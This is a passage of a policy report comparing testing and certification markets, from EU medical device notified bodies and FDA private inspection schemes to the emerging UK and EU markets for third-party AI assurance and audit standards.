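Europe's testers may also have helped bring about the law they benefit from. German inspection associations were examining boilers, and later cars, long before the EU had a common approval system. Legislators can more easily require third-party testing when experienced testers already exist. Illinois, by contrast, requires AI audits while qualified auditors are still scarce. The Illinois law gives new firms a reason to enter the market, but the vehicle industry doesn't show how quickly they could do so, since Europe already had a large inspection business.

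## Medical device testing: a changed rulebook and schemes that few used

Medical device testing gives a better idea of how quickly testers can expand when the law requires testing. In 2017 the European Union kept compulsory third-party assessment for riskier devices, but it rewrote the requirements and made every assessor qualify again. Certificates were hard to get for years afterwards. The United States, by contrast, accredited private organisations to review devices and inspect factories, but few manufacturers hired them.

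### Europe's first system and the PIP scandal

Three European directives, from 1990, 1993 and 1998, covered powered implants, other medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. A bandage manufacturer could declare its own compliance, but a manufacturer of pacemakers or artificial hips needed a certificate from a notified body. The manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state and paid that body's fees. With the certificate, it could sell the device across the EU.

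Notified bodies seldom tested devices themselves. They mainly audited the maker's procedures for designing, making and checking products (its quality system), and for the riskiest devices they also reviewed the design. The directives set broad goals and left much of the detail to standards and to each body's judgement. National governments decided which bodies were competent, some more strictly than others.

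Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, took advantage of this system to fill many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. The German body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and audited the company regularly, but it announced its visits, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

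TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Audits had continued for years without anyone outside PIP checking what was in the implants.

The EU had about 80 notified bodies for devices in 2012. From 2013, officials from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in inspecting them, and fewer than 60 remained by the time the new regulation began to affect them. The decline was partly intentional, since the reform was meant to remove weak assessors. The Commission had proposed the regulation in 2012, and a European Parliament committee then voted 32 to 0 for even closer scrutiny of notified bodies, according to Citeline's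 *European Parliament Committee Proposes Enhanced Device Reg Reforms*.

### Every assessor qualifies again

The Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) requires stronger clinical evidence and puts some devices into higher risk classes. It also requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits. A companion regulation greatly increased the share of diagnostic products that need a notified body.

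Existing bodies had to apply again for the types of device they wanted to assess, and a joint team of national and European officials examined each body. Applications opened in November 2017, but the first body didn't qualify until January 2019. Only 18 had qualified for medical devices by the end of 2020, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies.

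Meanwhile, more than 20,000 certificates issued under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024. The table shows how the new system grew. Most of its figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a Commission-funded survey of all the bodies. The numbers of bodies in the first two rows come from Team-NB.

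| Date | Designated bodies | Device applications to date | Device certificates to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 (end of 2020) | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 36 (end of 2022) | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 41 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 51 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The last fall in applications occurred because a few bodies changed how they counted. The difference between applications and certificates isn't an exact measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and about 9,700 of the applications were requests to change a certificate the maker already had.

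Certification has remained slow. In February 2026, 62% of the bodies that had certified a quality system said this usually took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. When the body also had to certify the product, 51% reported 13 to 18 months and another 41% reported longer.

### The 2023 extension

The EU had already postponed the regulation's start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. By early 2023 it was clear that notified bodies could not replace the old certificates in time. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* says notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed.

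In March 2023 the EU extended the time that older devices could stay on sale, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a maker had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract by that September. The EU also dropped a rule that would have forced sellers to remove older stock by a fixed date. The Commission said it aimed to reduce the risk of shortages, according to Chemycal's *Commissioner Kyriakides welcomes Council vote on the Medical Device Regulation extension*.

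The fear of shortages was reasonable. By the end of June 2024, a month after the original deadline, notified bodies had issued only about 8,900 certificates under the new regulation. Old and new certificates don't match one for one, but many devices would probably have lost their approval without the extension.

Device makers rushed to meet the new application deadline. They submitted about 5,800 applications in the four months to the end of June 2024, up from about 2,800 in the previous four months, but only 818 in the following two months. A notified body that hired enough assessors for the busiest months would soon have had too many.

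### Separating the causes of the shortage

Slow designation of certifying bodies was probably the biggest constraint at first. More than three years after the EU adopted the regulation, the number of bodies that could issue certificates was less than a quarter of the 2012 total. Britain's departure from the EU worsened the shortage by removing several experienced British bodies.

Designation seems to have become less of a problem later. By February 2026, 65% of applications had led to a signed contract within two months. Of the 524 reasons bodies gave for refusing applications, only 30 were a lack of resources. These figures may understate the problem, because they leave out makers that asked about an assessment but never formally applied. Makers also have fewer bodies to choose from than the total number, because a body can assess only the product types it has permission for. The most common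 reason for refusal, at 30%, was that the product fell outside those types.

Higher requirements have had a longer effect, and they slow down makers as well as assessors. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies, which assess medical devices, said that more than half of the files they received were complete. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), the maker accounts for 58% of certification time and the notified body for 42%. If those shares applied to a 15-month certification, a notified body that worked twice as fast would save only about three months.

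Missing guidance may explain many of the incomplete files, since makers can't easily assemble the right evidence until someone decides how much is enough. Official guidance on the clinical evidence needed for older devices appeared in April 2020, a month before the regulation was originally due to apply. The EU listed its first harmonised standards for the regulation in July 2021, two months after the delayed start. As late as May 2026, the Commission issued further rules to make assessments more predictable and consistent, according to *MedTech Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the device makers' association MedTech Europe.

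Files have become more complete as both sides have learned what to expect. The share of Team-NB's members who said that fewer than a quarter of files arrived complete fell from 57% in 2021 to 23% in 2025. We can't tell how much of this was due to guidance and how much to practice, but Stern found that American approvals sped up after the FDA published its criteria, which suggests that earlier guidance would have helped.

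A shortage of staff is harder to separate from slow designation. A body needs assessors who understand heart valves before it can get permission to assess them, but it may not want to pay those assessors while it waits. Most bodies are also small. In 2025 half of Team-NB's members had the equivalent of 22 or fewer full-time employees doing assessments, though the average was 91.

Notified bodies issued about 3,600 device certificates in the year to October 2023 and about 7,000 two years later. That is an increase of 94%, while the number of bodies rose by only 27%, so more bodies alone can't explain the growth. Some of the extra certificates came from bodies that had qualified earlier and were just finishing their first assessments. Changes in counting make the figures less reliable, and Team-NB's members reported slightly fewer new device certificates in 2025 than in 2024. Even so, the number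 of designated testers is a poor measure of how much testing they can do.

Staff numbers fell in 2025 for the first time in over ten years. Team-NB's members had 8% fewer employees doing assessments than a year earlier and 21% fewer contractors. *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, attributes the cuts to a lower workload. Many bodies apparently had too little work for their staff, even though makers still typically waited more than a year for a certificate.

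Deadline changes may explain part of this. If a notified body hires assessors for work due in 2024 and the law then lets its customers finish in 2028, it has to pay them while the work arrives more slowly. A body that put off hiring would have lost less. The extension probably protected patients from shortages, but it also gave notified bodies a reason to doubt the next deadline. As with the renewable energy mandates that Fabrizio studied, investors had to judge whether the government would keep to its own law, although the EU postponed its new requirements rather than abandoning them.

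These causes overlapped, and nobody has reliably measured how much each contributed. But a lack of demand can't explain the shortage in the first years, because makers needed certificates to stay in business and applied far faster than the bodies could respond.

### Changing the rules while testers are at work

The European case shows that a stricter standard can reduce testing capacity for several years even when customers must buy testing. In 2017 the notified bodies still had offices, experienced staff and clients, but without accreditation they could not legally work under the new rules.

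The EU could have let established bodies issue certificates under the new rules while officials assessed those bodies. OSHA did something similar when it temporarily recognised UL, but that protected UL from competition for years. In Europe, this approach would also have kept in business bodies whose competence was in doubt after the PIP scandal. It might have been more practical to finish the guidance and the designations before setting an expiry date for old certificates.

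Legislators risk less by making such a change to AI rules now, because few AI testers have accreditation that a new rule could cancel. The risk will grow if governments accredit testers early and then rewrite the requirements. Notified bodies already expect a similar problem with the AI Act, where Team-NB warns that device assessors may need another designation.

### The revision proposed in 2025

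In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's evaluation had found the rules caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a report on the negotiations, adds that repeated extensions had not solved the underlying problems.

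The proposal would match the amount of outside assessment more closely to a device's risk, with lighter requirements for well-established technology. Trevino points out in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would also end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates. That would save makers money, but renewals are a predictable source of income for notified bodies. A body deciding whether to train more assessors in 2026 therefore had to consider that the law might soon require less of their work.

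Fees are also uncertain. Notified bodies set their own fees, but the Commission wants the power to regulate those fees and to require discounts for micro and small companies. Several governments fear this could harm the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small companies themselves. About 65% of the medical device makers that Team-NB's members serve are micro or small, so a discount would apply to most of their clients, though probably to a smaller share of their revenue.

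By early December 2026, Parliament's public health committee had approved the plan with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a final text. In June, the Council had expected Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027. The extended deadlines for the riskiest older devices fall at the end of 2027, so makers and notified bodies were preparing for the existing rules while legislators negotiated changes to them.

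### American reviewers whose work the FDA repeated

Private assessors have never been as important in the United States as in Europe, because the FDA approves devices itself. A 1997 law let accredited private organisations review applications for some lower-risk devices, and the scheme opened in 1998. Most such devices reach the market when the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A private reviewer could assess that claim and send a recommendation to the FDA, which then had 30 days to decide.

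A device maker might get a quicker answer by using a private reviewer, but the law barred private review of permanent implants, life-sustaining devices and devices that needed clinical data. The FDA often repeated much of the private reviewer's work, so a maker could pay for an outside review and still have to answer the agency's questions. Private reviewers handled a small minority of applications. In 2017 the FDA committed to phasing out routine repeat reviews.

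The FDA had already published guidance for many common devices, and it formally accredited the reviewers. The guidance and accreditation didn't bring the reviewers much business, because hiring one gave most device makers little that the FDA didn't already provide.

### Accredited inspectors with almost nothing to inspect

A second scheme concerned factory inspections. The law required the FDA to inspect many American device factories every two years, but five or six years sometimes passed between visits. In 2008 FDA officials estimated that they inspected foreign makers of medium-risk devices, such as hearing aids, only once every 27 years, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

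In 2002 Congress told the FDA to accredit private inspectors. A device maker that also sold abroad could hire one to check its factory for several governments in a single visit. The inspector would report to the FDA, which would still decide whether the factory complied.

Enough organisations wanted to do the work. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007) found that 23 had applied and 17 had been accredited, although one later withdrew. In the first year, more applicants met the criteria than the law allowed the FDA to accept. All of the successful applicants already inspected device makers for at least one foreign government, so they had experienced staff and could enter the American market fairly cheaply.

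Between March 2004 and October 2006, accredited organisations carried out two independent inspections, while the FDA carried out about 3,470 of its own. This was partly because makers lacked interest and partly because the scheme was narrow. A factory qualified only if its last inspection had found no serious violations, it made medium-risk or high-risk devices, and the maker sold or planned to sell abroad. GAO's figures imply that accredited organisations could have done at most 277 of the FDA's inspections, or 8%, so uptake was under 1% even among eligible inspections.

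The FDA's training rules caused another bottleneck. Each inspector had to complete three joint inspections with FDA staff before working alone, and device makers had to volunteer their factories for this. Too few did, so by October 2006 only seven of the 16 remaining accredited organisations had an inspector who could work independently. Some people in the industry thought makers feared that trainees would take longer or that inspectors would be especially thorough in front of a colleague.

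GAO interviewed FDA officials, four accredited organisations, three trade associations and six makers about why so few companies took part. It was a small sample, and GAO warns against generalising from it, but the reasons are easy to understand:

- **Cost.** The FDA inspected factories for free, while a private inspector charged a fee.
- **Risk.** A maker that might not see an FDA inspector for five or six years would be inviting an inspection that could lead to penalties. One industry representative asked why a company would pay for a visit that might close it down.
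- **Duplication.** Makers weren't sure that the FDA would accept a private report without sending its own inspector. Some also doubted that one visit could really satisfy several governments, and one accredited organisation had told a client that it would do two separate inspections.
- **Waiting.** Some makers wanted their usual inspector to finish its training first, or wanted other companies to try the scheme before they did.

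Private inspections had some advantages for makers, who could schedule them months ahead, whereas the FDA usually gave about a week's notice. Makers also liked the idea of fewer visits, and one of the two completed inspections did cover American, European and Canadian requirements together. But these advantages evidently weren't enough to persuade many makers to take part. By January 2008 the total had risen only to five, and a separate pilot programme had also attracted few users, according to GAO (2008).

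The scheme is unusually good evidence about demand because the inspectors were competent and the FDA had settled what they should check. If a lack of recognised testers had been the main obstacle, accrediting 17 organisations should have led to more than a handful of inspections. Looser eligibility rules and easier training would have helped, but most makers still had no reason to pay for an inspection they could get free or might avoid for years.

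### One audit for several regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has been much more successful. It began as a pilot in 2014 and lets a device maker use one audit of its quality system to satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The auditor checks the system against ISO 13485, an international standard for such systems, and against the requirements of each country where the maker sells. The FDA generally accepts the audit report in place of its own routine inspection.

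In *FDA's Discouraging Third-Party MDSAP*, an opinion article, Ramaley (2014), an employee of a device maker, pointed to the failure of earlier American schemes and doubted that the new programme would make up for the shortfall in overseas inspections. The FDA had inspected only 5% of registered overseas makers in 2012, its busiest year until then.

By the end of 2025, however, Team-NB's members reported 3,059 MDSAP certificates, about one for every seven of their 21,142 ISO 13485 certificates. These figures exclude auditors outside Team-NB. We can't directly compare a stock of certificates with a count of inspections, but MDSAP is clearly much larger than a programme that produced five inspections in almost four years.

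Canada's rules probably explain much of the participation in MDSAP. Since 2019, Canada has required makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to have an MDSAP certificate. A company that has paid for the audit to sell there can use the same report elsewhere at little extra cost, so we can't tell how many makers would have joined for convenience alone.

Auditors also took less risk than a new AI tester would. Many were notified bodies whose staff already audited against ISO 13485. These staff had to learn each country's extra requirements, but they could still do European work if the programme failed.

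The EU isn't a full member of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026) calls for the EU to join and to accept MDSAP certificates as part of European approval, arguing that this would reduce duplication and costs. Device makers would gain, but notified bodies might sell fewer audits, since one audit could replace two.

California's voluntary scheme for AI testers looks more like the FDA's accredited inspections than like MDSAP, because a developer that hires a tester would pay for a review it could otherwise avoid and might not like the result. California could make the scheme more attractive by accepting the review in place of some other legal duty, or large customers could require a review. An agreement among governments to accept a single AI audit would help less for now. Device makers valued MDSAP because several countries already wanted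 to inspect their factories. In 2026, few governments required frontier developers to have any independent audit.

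## What AI testing firms and their customers say holds them back

When GAO asked device makers why they avoided private inspectors, the companies said the visits cost money and might lead to penalties. Since 2022, researchers have asked AI testing firms and their customers similar questions, mostly in Britain. Missing standards come up in every study, but weak demand, poor access to AI systems and a shortage of skilled staff come up almost as often.

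The British studies are about "AI assurance", which the government defines as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. This includes third-party testing, but also advice, training courses and a developer's checks on its own products.

### Few of the 524 firms are independent testers

The largest study is *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and about £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is roughly the firms' sales minus what they paid other firms for supplies.

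Only 84 of the 524 were specialists that sold assurance as part of their core business. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were businesses that applied assurance to AI they used themselves. The specialists produced £0.36 billion of the GVA, an average of about £4.3 million each. DSIT suggests that developers may be the largest group because they can see how their own models work, which outsiders often can't.

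Even 84 is probably too high a count of third-party testers, because a firm could qualify by selling advice or training without testing any models. But the study left out non-profits, universities and research organisations, so it would have missed a British equivalent of METR. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that third-party firms make up a "relatively small portion" of the market. It also puts the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, but doesn't explain how this relates to the 524.

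An official study in 2023 found only 17 specialists. DSIT treats the rise to 84 as growth, though a more thorough search could explain some of it. About 80% of the specialists also showed signs of growing. Many firms therefore seem to have entered the market while standards were still missing, as we would expect if they spend most of their money on staff and general software.

### Two forecasts for 2035

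DSIT forecasts that the British market could grow from £1.01 billion of GVA in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18.5% a year. The forecast assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the current barriers remain.

Less than a year later, the UK government raised the forecast to £18.8 billion, or growth of about 30% a year, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". The roadmap doesn't say how officials calculated the new figure or which barriers they meant.

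The condition attached to the higher forecast is about the use of AI, not the testing of it, so the difference of about £12.3 billion isn't necessarily the cost of leaving barriers such as missing standards in place. For example, if AI became cheaper, a hospital that couldn't afford a system before might buy one and pay to have it tested. The assurance market could then grow without any change in standards.

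The lower forecast assumes only that many barriers will persist, not that standards will still be missing in 2035. Neither forecast separates third-party testing from consultancy or developers' own tools, so we can't tell how much of either sum would pay for testing capacity.

The higher figure is very ambitious. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the GVA of Britain's whole AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. If assurance stayed the same size relative to that sector, the sector would have to reach about £220 billion for assurance to reach £18.8 billion. This is only a rough check, because the two studies define their markets differently.

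DSIT also estimates that customers could have been spending between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than they were. The range is wide, and the estimate doesn't show why they weren't spending the money.

### Four reasons the market might be too small

Frontier Economics, which did the economic analysis for DSIT, thinks the market is below its potential because of the four barriers mentioned earlier: gaps in information, benefits to people who don't pay, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure.

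A customer may not be able to tell a careful test from a careless one, and a tester knows less about a model than the company that built it. A standard for test methods would help with the customer's problem but wouldn't give the tester access to the model.

A standard would also do little to increase demand for audits that mostly benefit people other than the developer paying for them. Suppose an audit costs a developer £1 million and leads it to fix a fault that would have cost the developer £0.4 million and the public £5 million. The audit is worth doing, but a developer that considers only its own costs won't buy it, however good the test is. A law, a subsidy or the threat of being sued could change that.

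Part of the uncertainty about the market is doubt about future rules. DSIT says its economic analysis found uncertainty about how Britain would apply its rules to AI and how those rules would interact with foreign laws, particularly the EU's AI Act. A new technical standard would remove only part of that doubt.

Frontier Economics suggests five kinds of policy: raising awareness of AI risks and the benefits of assurance, giving customers incentives to buy it, accrediting products and professionals, supporting research, and encouraging consortiums. Of these, only accreditation deals directly with who is competent to test AI.

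### What testers want from a standard

Most of the assurance providers that British regulators interviewed for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) stressed the importance of well-defined, universally accepted technical standards and of a way to become accredited against them. The paper was published by the DRCF, a forum in which several regulators, including those for communications and competition, work together on digital issues. The DRCF didn't publish the number of interviews.

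But the providers didn't think standards would be enough. Many said that standards could turn assurance into box-ticking if there were no enforceable rules, and that laws would be hard to enforce without standards. Many also thought regulators could help raise demand. Customers mainly bought assurance to protect their reputations, although foreign laws were becoming more important.

The providers had prioritised work on foreign rules such as the AI Act, and said they weren't yet ready to offer services for Britain's own rules on online safety and digital markets. They seem to have put their effort where foreign laws created demand.

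Providers also struggled to get access to clients' systems and data, especially when the client had bought its AI from someone else. Some providers placed their own staff in the client's team, and others had clients write access into their contracts with suppliers. DRCF also heard that small providers might lack the people to do high-quality custom work, while large ones might lack expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition.

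Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked 15 people who worked in AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training what a professional assurance industry would need (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025). The interviewees agreed most strongly that consensus-based standards are important.

The interviewees were much less happy with existing standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for a company's internal management of AI. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount, and that you "could build a Walmart between the two". Some interviewees thought even an imperfect standard would create momentum, while others feared that one would discredit the profession.

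Testers who ask for standards don't all want the same kind. Some of the DRCF's interviewees preferred standards for particular uses of AI rather than broad frameworks. A general standard might be finished sooner, but it could still leave these testers unsure what to build.

Groves and colleagues' interviewees expected the industry to become more professional mainly through regulation and the market. One interviewee who worked on certifying auditors wanted compulsory annual audits in 2027, which would leave "a couple of years to build up the ecosystem". On this view, setting a deadline first would give the industry a reason to develop its methods. But most interviewees doubted that they could rely on regulation while governments were moving away from it.

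### What the British government decided to fund

The UK government based its 2025 roadmap on DSIT's economic analysis, commissioned research, and meetings with industry, regulators and assurance providers. The roadmap lists four barriers for third-party firms: unclear quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and limited innovation. DSIT had identified low demand as a problem ten months earlier, but it isn't among the four.

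The quality of AI assurance is unclear partly because standards are missing. The roadmap says that technical standards are still developing, and that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

Even so, the government decided against building its policy around accrediting firms or certifying their methods. It thought the market wasn't mature enough and that certifying a method too early could imply a consensus that didn't exist. Instead it planned to convene a consortium to write a code of ethics, define the skills assurers need and work out what information they should get from clients. This would help firms hire and train people, but laboratories still wouldn't know which test will become the standard.

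The roadmap says that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods "are currently weak" and announces an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Split equally among the 84 specialist firms DSIT counted, the fund would give each about £130,000, less than the price of the cheapest frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. Applications were due to open in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, listed the fund as active that July but named no recipients.

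### What customers say

Many customers know too little about AI testing to have firm views on its standards. DSIT's study included a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules, and 43% said they had limited understanding of both British and foreign approaches to regulation. Almost all respondents (98%) were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% were familiar with red-teaming. Companies unfamiliar with red-teaming are unlikely to be delaying purchases of it because they are waiting for a standard.

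The survey also asked what made the language of assurance hard to understand and use. The most common answer was a lack of international standardisation of terms (31%), while 25% cited a lack of British standardisation. These answers are about vocabulary, so they don't show how many companies put off buying a test because there was no agreed method.

Government buyers in defence, national security and policing described more specific problems. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025, with support from Imperial College London. The study lists six supply-side problems and eight demand-side problems.

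Missing standards and certification appear on both lists. Without them, suppliers find it hard to prove that their work is good, and officials find it hard to judge which supplier to hire. Officials often adapt their own internal processes instead, so in this case the lack of standards reduces demand. We couldn't classify this neatly as one problem or the other.

But a certificate wouldn't solve the other problems on the lists. Suppliers have little reason to develop a service if they don't know whether the project will continue after its pilot. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence won't arrive until 2027. Buyers may also need suppliers with security clearance, and they can't easily share secret data with suppliers that lack it.

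Longer contracts can support much larger testing operations. QinetiQ, a British defence company, tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under long-term agreements, and a contract announced in May 2025 was worth £1.5 billion. That work covers military equipment in general, so it doesn't show how much the ministry would pay for AI testing.

At a workshop on AI assurance held at a summit in Glasgow, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field, according to *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (Pratt, March 2026). Pratt's employer, the Partnership on AI, ran the workshop with Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. When the organisers asked which policies would do most to raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater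 transparency, such as public registers of how organisations use AI.

It is notable that so many people at a summit about AI standards named low demand, since they might be expected to blame missing standards. But the Partnership on AI had just published a report on low demand, which could have influenced their answers. We also can't tell from the 52% figure how many people thought standards were an equally large gap.

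That report, the Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, says that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand for independent assurance, and that demand will grow as assurers improve. Developers may open their systems to assurers if enough buyers ask for assured products, but the report says governments may have to act more directly.

### How often each problem comes up

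The table shows which problems each study names. A dash means that the problem isn't among the study's main findings or barriers.

| Study | Who took part | Standards | Demand | Access | Skills | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022), by a UK government unit | Developers, assurance providers and executives | Yes | High priority in two of three sectors | – | High priority in all three sectors | Yes |
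| DRCF | Assurance providers | Most providers | Widespread view that regulators could help | Yes | Many providers | – |
| DSIT | Business leaders and members of the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Groves and colleagues | 15 assurance professionals and experts | Strongest agreement | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| UK government roadmap | Industry, regulators and assurance providers | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
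| Karner and colleagues | Officials and suppliers in defence and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pratt | Workshop attendees, plus the organisers' research | Yes | 52% of attendees | Yes | – | – |

All seven studies mention standards, six mention demand, five mention access, five mention skills, and three mention funding. These counts don't show which problems are most serious, because a study may mention minor problems as well as serious ones.

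The studies also draw on one another. DSIT cites the DRCF's interviews several times, the roadmap uses DSIT's economic analysis, and Karner and colleagues cite the roadmap on how hard it is to prove quality. A complaint from a few providers in 2024 could therefore appear in several later reports.

Frontier Economics reports that supply lagged behind potential demand, while Groves and colleagues say that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. Both could be right if there are too few testers for everyone who might benefit from a test but more than enough for those willing to pay for one.

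### Who gains from the answers

Testers would benefit from much of what they ask for, especially compulsory audits and standards based on their own methods. In Groves and colleagues' interviews, people from several organisations said their own organisation was best placed to develop standards, and many said the same about certifying professionals. The researchers acknowledge that their interviewees had "complex and potentially misaligned incentives".

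Some of the published reports come from organizations with similar interests. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, part of a series that the testing firm Resaro released with the Partnership on AI, calls for standard approaches to evaluation and for incentives to hire assurers. Resaro may be right, but it would also gain business if governments followed its advice.

Customers also have reasons to answer less than candidly. A company that doesn't want to pay for a test can say it is waiting for clearer rules rather than admit it doesn't care about the result. The officials in the defence study are more convincing because they admitted that their own side often lacked the knowledge to choose a supplier.

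### Looking for an investment that someone delayed

No respondent quoted in these studies describes a testing firm cancelling or postponing a particular laboratory, tool or hiring plan because standards were missing. The closest evidence is CDEI's 2022 finding of "considerable hesitancy to invest resources" in assurance techniques or standards that might not fit future regulation.

That finding is about adopting assurance, so it mainly describes customers. When CDEI asked people to choose the three most pressing barriers in their sector, regulatory uncertainty was a high priority in finance but a low one in connected and automated vehicles. It didn't appear in recruitment, where CDEI may have had fewer respondents.

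In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) says the Partnership on AI's report found many organisations in "wait-and-see mode", reluctant to invest in assurance until regulation became clearer. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance, and gives no example of a company that waited and no figure for the investment held back. These organisations may also be waiting for a law rather than a test method.

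Karner and colleagues report that British security agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside assurers, and had the skills to build their own assurance teams. The agencies still do most of the work themselves and use outside tools only for specialised tasks. Their investment built in-house capacity instead of third-party capacity, and outside testers may now find it hard to win that work.

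The lack of a clear example doesn't prove that nobody delayed an investment. The people questioned in most of these studies already worked in assurance or used AI, so the studies would have missed an investor who looked at the market and stayed out. A better survey would ask testers and investors about a specific purchase, such as a private test set or a secure site, and whether they would make it sooner if a standard appeared, a law required the test, or a developer promised access to its models.

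## AI audit markets created by law or by a published standard

Laws and standards adopted since 2021 give some evidence of how testers and customers have acted, beyond what they said in the surveys would make them invest. The European Union and New York City have made certain assessments compulsory. ISO and IEC published a voluntary standard, and California decided to give official status to testers, though hiring them is optional.

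| Case | Must anyone buy an assessment? | Was there a usable standard? | Who had entered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for some systems, but not before December 2027 | Only for quality management | Existing product assessors were waiting for designation |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, every year since July 2023 | Yes, a simple calculation with no pass mark | Small AI audit firms and employment consultancies |
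| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Yes, for managing AI but not for testing models | Established certification firms |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Nobody could apply yet |

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, ranks job applicants or performs a safety function inside a regulated product. The requirements are general, and harmonised standards are meant to give companies the detail they need to work from.

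The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Once they publish one, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

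The standards were late. The Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to a timetable published by the Council of the EU. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month that most high-risk duties were due to begin.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the usual final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. Any comments from the consultation would go into the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saved time but gave testers reason to expect an early revision, so an investor in specialised equipment might reasonably wait for the second version.

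EN 18286, the first of a larger set of standards, appeared in July 2026. It covers how a provider of AI systems should organise its quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Laboratories still had no harmonised method for measuring properties such as the accuracy of a face-recognition system. In late November the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations writing the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

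### When a missing standard creates work for testers

Under the AI Act, a missing standard can give testers more customers. Article 43 lets the maker of a high-risk biometric system choose between assessing the system itself and hiring a notified body, provided it has fully applied harmonised standards. If no such standards exist, or the maker has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this rule remains after the changes of July 2026.

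The Commission can also write a substitute, called a common specification, if the standards bodies deliver late. Such a specification counts as a standard in the table.

| Type of system | Maker applies all the relevant standards | Standards are missing or the maker doesn't apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system for a private customer | Maker can assess it alone | Notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | Maker can assess it alone | A public authority acts as the notified body |
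| System for hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | Maker alone | Maker alone |
| Product that always needs outside assessment, such as a pacemaker | Notified body | Notified body |
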